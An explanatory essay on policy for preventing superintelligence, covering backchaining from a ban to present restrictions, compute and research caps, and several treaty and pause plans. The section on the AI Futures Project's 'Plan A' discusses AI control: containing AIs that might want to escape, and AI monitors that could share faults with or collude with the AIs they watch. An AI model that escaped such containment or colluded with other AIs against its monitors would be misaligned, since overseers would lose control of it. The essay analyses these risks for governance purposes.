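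Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job. Tegmark thinks AI has a similar substitute in "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding new medicines or driving cars. Tool AI could satisfy most customers, but it would appeal less to a company or an army that wanted to be more capable than its rivals, because choosing it would mean giving up that advantage.

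Scher notes that AI is easier to restrain than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten its owner along with everyone else, while nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, as in the second game. Scher concedes that AI, unlike nuclear or chemical weapons, is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

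## Reasoning backwards from superintelligence to present restrictions

Countries that wanted to limit AI as they once limited CFCs would have to decide what to restrict and how soon to start. People who want to prevent superintelligence often answer both questions by backchaining, or reasoning backwards from the outcome they fear to what governments should restrict now.

### A method from a medical program

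The method is older than the debate about superintelligence. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of its builders, explain in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) that the program stored most of its knowledge as rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

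A program can use such rules in two directions. Suppose it has the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, it starts with the fact that A is true and concludes B, then C. In backward chaining, it starts with C as the conclusion to test and works back through B to A, then asks the doctor about A. MYCIN mostly worked backwards, which kept its questions relevant to the diagnosis. UT Austin's lecture notes *Rule-Based Expert Systems* call this procedure "backchaining", the word that people in AI safety now use for planning.

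Many planners reason this way without using the word. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour present a chart of ControlAI's strategy that "backtracks from the desired outcome", an international ban on superintelligence. A ban needs a powerful group of countries behind it. Their governments will push for a ban only if they feel pressure from many directions, which requires lawmakers and the public to know about the danger. ControlAI's staff therefore spend their time briefing lawmakers.

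People who want to prevent an outcome have to block every chain of events that could lead to it, whereas the diagnostic program MYCIN needed only one chain of rules to establish a conclusion. If either more chips or better algorithms would be enough for superintelligence, a government that wants to stop it has to restrict both, because a company can choose whichever is easier.

### The argument in five steps

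Applied to superintelligence, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody should build superintelligence yet.
2. Building it requires certain things, such as chips and someone (or something) to do the research.
3. There is a last point at which governments can still reliably stop it by restricting those things.
4. Nobody knows exactly when that point will come, and a restriction takes time to agree and enforce.
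5. Governments should therefore act early enough for the restriction to take effect before the earliest plausible date for that point.

The first step is a judgment about danger, so someone who expects superintelligence to be safe can reject the argument there. The third step is easy to misread, because the last chance to stop superintelligence may come well before anyone builds it. Kokotajlo argues similarly in *The date of AI Takeover* that, for AI risk in general, the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could be years before the most dangerous systems exist.

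*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies several developments that could take this ability away from governments, including the spread of chips, better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. If a company publishes such a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Better algorithms would make secret projects easier to hide. Suppose training a dangerous model would take 50,000 chips today. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, it would take about 200 chips after five years and about eight after eight years, few enough to fit in a single server. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

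With AGI, monitoring the people who do this research might no longer be enough to control it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Once AI systems can do the research, governments would have to control how companies run their existing models as well as how they train new ones, and this would require much more invasive inspections.

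These reasons support putting the last reliable stopping point at or before AGI, but they don't establish when it will come. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will arrive, and recommends that governments act soon to keep their options open, using measures that impose relatively small burdens today.

### How early the decision must come

Suppose superintelligence follows 12 months after AGI, and an enforceable agreement takes 30 months from the decision to seek one. Governments then have to make that decision 18 months before AGI. If the step to superintelligence takes ten years instead, they can wait until seven and a half years after AGI.

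Both results assume that governments could still stop development until the day before superintelligence arrives. If they can stop it reliably only until AGI exists, they have to decide 30 months before AGI, however long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. The table gives the deadline for these three cases and for faster and slower agreements.

| How long after AGI governments can still stop | Agreement takes 6 months | Agreement takes 30 months | Agreement takes 12 years |
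|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 months before AGI | 30 months before AGI | 12 years before AGI |
| 12 months | 6 months after AGI | 18 months before AGI | 11 years before AGI |
| 10 years | 9.5 years after AGI | 7.5 years after AGI | 2 years before AGI |

In the 18-month case, governments make the decision before AGI, but the agreement takes effect a year after AGI. The argument that restrictions must be in force before AGI therefore depends not only on a fast step from AGI to superintelligence but also on the claim that AGI would make stopping unreliable.

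Thirty months would be quick for a major arms-control treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear weapons treaty in 1991, and it took effect three years later, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. An AI agreement that took as long would miss the deadline even in the slow case, unless governments began negotiating two years before AGI.

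Some agreements have come together much faster. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coalition of states set itself a two-year deadline to ban cluster munitions and allowed voting, so that no single country could block the result. The ban drew 111 signatures, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Similar absences would defeat the purpose of an agreement on superintelligence, since most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

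Preparing to check compliance takes time too. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms-control agreements had no oversight, and that countries made no new agreements with independent verification in the 2000s. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal methods ready in months and more robust ones in a few years.

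### A gamble on how long the step takes

Nobody knows whether the step from AGI to superintelligence would take one year or ten. Suppose each is equally likely and an agreement takes 30 months to reach. A government that planned for the average of five and a half years would wait until three years after AGI to decide. There is a 50% chance that superintelligence would already have existed for two years by then.

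It makes more sense to compare the two possible mistakes. If governments decide 18 months before AGI and the step turns out to take ten years, the agreement takes effect nine years earlier than necessary. Call the cost of those years C. It includes the medicines, discoveries and economic growth that better AI would have brought. If governments wait and the step takes only a year, superintelligence arrives before the agreement does. Call the average harm from that H. If *q* is the chance that the step is fast, deciding early is better when:

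q × H > (1 − q) × C

If the chance of a fast step is 50%, deciding early is better when H is greater than C. At 10%, H has to be more than nine times C, and at 1%, more than 99 times. H is an average because superintelligence might turn out well. If it would lead to disaster one time in ten and otherwise do no harm, the disaster must be more than ten times as bad as C to justify deciding early at 50%. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction will easily accept that it is that bad, but someone who expects most of the harm to be economic disruption may not.

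The date of AGI is also uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2032, and the step to superintelligence still has two equally likely lengths. Of the six equally likely combinations, a decision in mid-2027 is early enough for all six, one in mid-2029 for five, and one in mid-2031 for four. After that, the chance of being in time falls to 50% and stays there until mid-2036. Most of the benefit of acting early is therefore lost in the first few years.

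Governments might prefer to wait for better evidence about how fast the step from AGI to superintelligence would be. Before AGI arrives, they could learn something about the likely speed from the measurements that AI companies publish. But they would miss the deadline if they waited for the clearest evidence of a fast step, which would be the step itself.

Preparation could let governments wait longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that they build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide, without yet deciding to use it. If this cut the time needed for an agreement from 30 months to six, governments facing a 12-month step from AGI to superintelligence could make the final decision six months after AGI, when they would know much more. Building the Off Switch would probably take months or longer,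 so they would still have to start early, but preparing to halt is a much smaller sacrifice than halting.

The draft treaty with the START figures accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's notes advise against smaller first steps that only keep the option of a halt open. They describe the situation as already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. The two positions are close, because a government that wanted to halt immediately would need most of the machinery that the Off Switch requires. The Off Switch is easier to defend to people who aren't convinced of the danger, but it fails if governments build it and then hesitate too long to use it.

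### Blocking what every route needs

Once governments know when to act, they still have to decide what to restrict. Removing something that is necessary for superintelligence blocks every route to it, while removing something that is only helpful slows one route and gives companies a reason to invest in another.

If the four routes from AGI to superintelligence would take three, four, five and six years, blocking the fastest delays superintelligence by only one year. Blocking the fastest three delays it by at most three years, and probably less, because their money and researchers would move to the fourth. With more routes, the next fastest is likely to be closer behind, so planners have more reason to look for a requirement that all the routes share.

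Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, use this reasoning against a proposal to ban new data centres in the United States. They expect that AI companies would respond by working more on algorithms, using the data centres they already have, or building new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They cite an estimate by Karpathy that training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that nearly 600-fold fall comes from better chips, so it overstates how much companies could gain from algorithms alone. But the general point holds, because companies don't need new data centres in any one country to build superintelligence, even though they would help.

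Computing power in general is a much better candidate for a shared requirement. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, points out that massive computation with neural networks is the only known way to make powerful general AI. Computing power is also unusually easy to control at the source. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

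However, superintelligence may not always need so many chips, because a new method might learn as efficiently as the human brain. A limit on chips would then block today's methods but not the new one. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the scale of training. If governments limit only one of the two, AI can keep improving through the other.

The limit on research is also meant to keep large numbers of chips necessary for training powerful AI. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be far more burdensome and would fail sooner. It cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as an example of how much one publication can change. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but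 they see no other way to keep the rest of their plan working.

A shared requirement is a good target for restriction when it is hard to replace, easy to observe and not essential to much else. Electricity and mathematics are shared requirements too, but nobody proposes to ban them. Large clusters of AI chips are hard to replace and easy to observe, at least for now, but they do less well on the third criterion because the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

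### Superintelligence and its precursors

Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its **precursors**, meaning all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it. They think a country should be willing to ban superintelligence unilaterally, since an uncontrollable AI would threaten its owner too. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home while it seeks an international agreement.

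Precursors are different because they are valuable in themselves. Armies use AI in war, biologists use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and programmers rely on AI for much of their work. A country that gave these up alone would fall behind rivals that didn't. Leahy and Alfour therefore want countries to restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough of them have joined.

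Such a condition helps with the race described earlier, because a country that has signed a conditional agreement doesn't have to hold back until its rival does. The agreement still needs inspections, and waiting for enough countries to join delays its entry into force, which makes the deadline for starting even earlier.

ControlAI's earlier plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, draws the line differently. It lists a ban on precursors "such as automated AI research and hacking" among the policies that individual countries can adopt immediately. Leahy and Alfour mostly discuss chips and existing AI systems, so they may not have meant to rule out national limits on automated research, but such research clearly fits their definition of a precursor.

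The difference matters because a national ban on superintelligence alone would restrict very little until late in development. A company could build an AGI, have it improve its own software and release a slightly better model every month without breaking the law, as long as no model was clearly superintelligent. By the time one was, it might be too late to enforce the ban. If only joint agreements can restrict the earlier steps, preventing superintelligence depends almost entirely on reaching those agreements in time.

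The first article of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids countries to develop superintelligence. It also forbids activities that materially advance towards it, because of "uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The second ban applies the fourth step of the backchaining argument. If governments knew exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, they could allow every run before it.

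The treaty defines superintelligence as AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI might meet this definition and still fall short of Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. The treaty defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence, including precursor steps that later articles list in detail. Developers who exceed the treaty's limits without permission are assumed to be aiming for superintelligence, so an inspector doesn't have to prove their intent.

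### Can a long chain of reasoning support a ban?

If each of the argument's five steps has an 80% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. At 90% each, it rises to 59%. A planner who finds each step convincing can easily overlook how doubtful the conclusion is.

But a restriction can be worthwhile even if the argument for it is probably wrong, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. By the earlier comparison, a 33% chance that the restriction is needed would justify it if the harm it prevents is more than about twice the harm done by restricting unnecessarily. The comparison also assumes the restriction would work. Miotti and colleagues put the chance that their campaign achieves an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million.

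A more serious danger is that planners commit to one imagined future. Before the Second World War, Japanese naval strategists expected a single decisive battle with the American fleet and worked back from it to decide which ships to build. They paid too little attention to protecting merchant shipping, which American submarines later devastated. Similarly, governments that planned only for giant training runs could be unprepared if superintelligence came from a new method or from a million copies of an existing model. They can reduce this risk by starting with measures that would help in many futures, such as locating the world's AI chips.

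Every plan gives up some valuable uses of precursors. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI systems, and would make exceptions for specialised ones such as self-driving cars. This would preserve much of what AI already offers, but not what more capable general systems might have offered. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would mean at least a significant slowdown in general-purpose AI, with the loss of economic and military advantages. Whether these losses are justified depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how soon it would follow its precursors.

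### How far upstream to go

Working backwards has no obvious stopping point, because every precursor has precursors of its own. Superintelligence needs chips, which need factories, which need engineers, who need universities. A commenter on *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines that this could end with inspectors visiting every chip factory, phones doing almost no computing of their own, and programmers needing a government licence and permission to write software. The commenter compares this to imperial China's controls on gunpowder and expects countries with such a ban to lose to rivals with better weapons.

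Under the backchaining argument, governments should act at the *latest* point that is still reliable, which limits the restrictions it can justify. Banning computer science degrees would damage far more of ordinary life than limiting large chip clusters, and it would take decades to have much effect. If limiting chips is enough, the argument does not support banning the degrees.

Uncertainty weakens this limit, because a planner who wants to be completely safe can always find a reason to go one step further back. If the planner treats human extinction as infinitely bad, H in the earlier formula is infinite, which justifies any restriction, however burdensome, as long as there is the slightest chance that it is needed. To avoid this, planners also have to count the dangers of the restrictions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and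 researchers, although they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Enforcement could also lead to war. Each further step back adds to these dangers, and at some point they outweigh the extra safety.

### Can a court enforce a ban on an outcome?

Even a well-chosen restriction has to work as law. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The law has to prevent the harm, but if extinction defines the offence, a court can't be sure that someone has committed it until extinction has happened.

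The lawyer recommends precise limits on precursors, as in nuclear agreements. Those agreements use thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An inspector can measure all of these without judging whether a particular bomb might end humanity. For AI, the lawyer suggests looking at abilities and gives two only as illustrations: a system copying itself without human help, and a system systematically deceiving people.

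One reply is that courts already deal with vague ideas. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* points out that murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. Even a ban that was easy to evade might slow research, because most scientists want to publish their work and do something their society approves of. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one about superintelligence. Companies would also have strong reasons to work up to the edge of a vague rule, as they do with tax law, especially if the only penalty were a fine.

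The objection is weaker against the draft treaty's definition, which depends on what an AI *could* do, so in principle the ban applies before any harm. But nobody could safely test whether an AI can destroy humanity, so the treaty relies on numerical limits for enforcement and uses the definition mainly to explain the purpose of those limits.

Companies can also get around numerical limits. The lawyer expects that policymakers left to themselves would limit computing power because it is easy to measure, and that companies would then find ways to build dangerous systems that stay under the limits. To prevent this, the draft treaty would let the head of a new international agency change the limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. This would make the rules harder to exploit, but also harder to predict for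 companies trying to obey them.

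## Where different plans draw the line

Planners who agree on using numerical limits propose very different ones. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), while Aguirre would allow runs a thousand times as large. The *AI 2027* forecasters would let AI reach the level of the best human minds before pausing, and the heads of OpenAI propose limits that rise over time. These planners disagree mostly about the last point at which people could safely stop.

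### A limit below today's best models

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require permission and supervision for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Some well-known models had already exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models under the agreement.

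The limit is low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous AI. Setting it too low means people lose some useful AI, but the whole agreement may fail if it is too high.

Inspectors would also look for the chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, the 16 chips together would take two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who hid a cluster of that size could run small experiments but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

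The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other countries. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI projects. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and strong protections against misuse are in place.

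Such an agreement would need a near-perfect record, because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues would still let countries keep their AI chips, so a government that openly broke the agreement could begin a large training run quickly. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

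Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve useful AI and make the agreement easier to accept. They expect monitoring and firm enforcement to be enough, which assumes governments would confront a violator within months.

A bigger problem has arisen since 2025. The agreement concentrates on training, but Anthropic's existing models already lead part of its AI research and could keep helping to find better algorithms even if governments froze training now. The ban on research would therefore have to cover work by AI as well as by people, and inspectors would need to see what companies ask their models to do.

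### Why a cap on training wears away

A cap on training gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose the operations needed for a given result fall to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After *n* years, a fixed cap *C* allows developers to build what would have taken this many operations at the start:

C × 3ⁿ

If the number of operations needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years. A run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

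That is more than most leading models now use. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the threefold rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation run within the 10²⁴ cap after a little over four years.

Governments could lower the cap to compensate. But to keep it equally strict for five years, they would have to reduce it to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Soon afterwards, they would have to inspect ordinary computers.

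This is the main reason the agreement also restricts research. It would let inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden work. The table shows how many times more a fixed cap would allow if these restrictions slowed progress but didn't stop it.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
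|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times | 3.5 billion times |
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 58 times | 3,300 times |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |

Governments could keep a cap useful for decades by occasionally lowering it if the rate were 1.2 times a year, but not for nearly that long if it were three times a year.

The cap might itself slow the erosion, if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that developers working at small scale gain much less efficiency. Relying on this would be risky, because another discovery like the transformer could use up two years of the expected margin at once.

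### Twenty years without AIs improving AIs

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. In its first phase, countries pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people can't control. In the second, they build international institutions to keep rivalry or a rogue project from undoing those laws. Scientists then work on measuring intelligence and designing AI that is safe from the start.

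One condition for the first phase is that no AI improves another AI, which puts the last safe stopping point at the start of the feedback loop. This ban has an important advantage over a cap on training because it applies to systems of any size and does not weaken as algorithms become more efficient.

Deciding what counts as improving is difficult. A programmer who accepts an AI's suggestion for one line of training code has arguably used AI to improve AI. In August 2026, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development. A literal ban on using AI to improve AI would have stopped nearly all of that work as it was then done, while a ban only on research without human involvement would have stopped none of it.

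ControlAI's later *Direct Institutional Plan* calls for a ban on "automated AI research", which leaves more room for ordinary coding tools. But lawmakers would still have to decide how much automation to allow. A ban on work that AI leads under human supervision would have affected less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August. In February, a government could have presented this ban as a precaution that would disrupt very little, but by August it would have taken away something the company relied on.

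Enforcement would also be harder than for a cap, because inspectors could not just count chips. They would need to read records of what the models did, and companies regard those records as commercially sensitive.

This condition would not be enough on its own either, because human engineers could still build larger models or find a new method, and twenty years is long enough for that to matter a great deal.

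### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* draws the line just before AI combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre would encourage systems that lack at least one of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being very capable. A brilliant general system would also be acceptable if it only answered questions and could not act independently.

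The essay argues for stopping before such a system exists, rather than building it and then deciding whether it is too dangerous. By then its owners would have spent a fortune on it and would be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody might leak or steal it.

As a backstop, Aguirre proposes capping the computation used to build a model at 10²⁷ operations and the computation used to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies would have to report their computation once it reached 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ a second.

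Aguirre's training cap is much looser than the one in MIRI's agreement. The gap equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the training compute Aguirre would allow. Aguirre accepts that a cap must be quite low to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption, but his caps are mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

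The limit on speed is meant to address the danger of a million copies of one AGI working together, which a training cap does not cover. At 10²⁰ operations a second, one system could use at most about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. The limit covers connected networks as well as single ones, although a company could try to argue that its million copies were separate systems.

Chips could enforce much of this. Manufacturers can build them to work only in a known location or to connect only with chips on an approved list. A regulator could also license a model for a small amount of computation at a time, and switch it off by refusing to renew the licence. Only a handful of large hardware companies would have to cooperate.

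Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would be responsible for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies involved. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

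Autonomy is the weakest part of this line, because a customer can often turn a model that only answers questions into an agent with a fairly short program that passes its answers to other software and returns the results. The developer's proof that the model was passive would then offer little assurance. Liability is also a poor deterrent if a company expects AGI to make it dominant, or if nobody would survive the accident to bring a lawsuit.

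Aguirre anticipates the second problem and says that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks. Its advantage is speed, since legislators can clarify liability law while they set up a proper regulator. In the meantime, the plan would let judges halt dangerous training. Later, developers would need licences and, for the most capable systems, would have to give numerical safety guarantees before starting development.

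The restrictions have no fixed end date. Aguirre allows that people might choose to build a controllable AGI after a worldwide discussion. The caps would need regular revision in any case, because as hardware got cheaper, smaller clusters and eventually single chips would reach them.

### A pause at the level of human genius

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, draws the line much later. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States makes good decisions while other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when it suits them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

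The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China to control new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. China agrees because it shares some of the American fears and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie.

From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment and most of the world's other problems. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says the last step comes quickly mainly for the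 sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

The plan has a deadline because agreements don't last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If countries do nothing while an agreement holds, they may end up back in the race having gained nothing. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, also continue while the world waits for better AI.

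The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If that rate held for all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, inspectors would miss 300,000, compared with the 16 that MIRI's agreement allows outside monitored sites. The group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but this depends heavily on keeping better algorithms away from it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in less than four years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them can do today.

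*Plan A* may also pause too late by stopping at the level of human genius. If Genewein and colleagues are right that enough fast AGIs would together amount to superintelligence, the AGIs would already be superintelligent as a group when the pause began, even though no single system had gone far beyond people.

The plan relies on control, meaning security that works even if the AIs want to escape. The AIs' data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything these AIs did and report anything suspicious to people, while human experts tried to break the defences. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a true superintelligence.

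Using AIs to watch other AIs is a serious answer for one genius in a data centre, but a less convincing one for billions, because the monitors might share the same faults as the AIs they watch or cooperate with them. Scher and colleagues make a related objection to any plan that relies on AI to solve alignment. They argue that early AGIs may be unable to solve it, and that more capable ones are riskier to build. Even if AIs can solve it, people need a good reason to trust their work.

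*Plan A* addresses the charge that such work would be rushed, because it gives the AIs years to do it and removes most of the pressure to race. The remaining disagreement is about which is more likely to fail first, a decades-long international halt or the security around a very large number of brilliant AIs. There are historical examples of such halts, but none of securing AIs like these.

### Preparing to slow down without saying when

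The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* avoids choosing a line and asks only for "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, according to the text that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints in his newsletter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter does not call for any change of pace now.

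This helps explain how it attracted such a broad group, since people who would stop at very different points can all want the ability to stop. The group includes the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, turned the request into specific proposals. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) give 23 recommendations that they call "low-regret", meaning that the government would lose little by following them even if the danger turned out to be small. One is to use existing US-China talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways of checking compliance. Another is for countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together.

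Fist and colleagues find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. A government that doubts the first claim could still support the third, because an option is most useful when nobody knows whether it will be needed.

Nobody has agreed on when to use it, so a company could always argue that the danger had not yet arrived. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a trigger in advance, but they would still have to argue about where to draw the line.

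American officials also worry that slowing down would let China take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, similarly puts China six to seven months behind. But it estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not draw on American companies' work, for example by training on their models' answers, copying proven methods or obtaining their secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

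The two estimates are compatible, because catching up is easier than overtaking. A Chinese company could catch up by using what American companies had already discovered, but to overtake them it would have to make its own discoveries. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' chips or their use of automated research would shrink their lead but not necessarily end it. This makes a moderate slowdown by one country look more feasible than many people assume. It gives much less support to the idea that one country could stop indefinitely, since even a slow rival would eventually pass it.

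### Limits that rise as monitoring improves

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, while insisting that AI developers must keep building more intelligent systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit.

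On this view, the last safe place to stop is wherever people are about to lose the ability to monitor what AI is doing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested a way to measure the approach to that point a few days earlier. **Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

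loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a proposal for companies to agree not to go below a certain loss until they have, for example, a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. It reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

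A limit on perplexity would catch much of the progress that makes a cap on computation, like MIRI's, less effective. With a better pretraining algorithm, a company can build a more capable model without using more operations, but the model's perplexity will still fall.

The measure would miss what happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares OpenAI's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports a comparison from his article, based on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that shows how much this omission matters.

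| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit near GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

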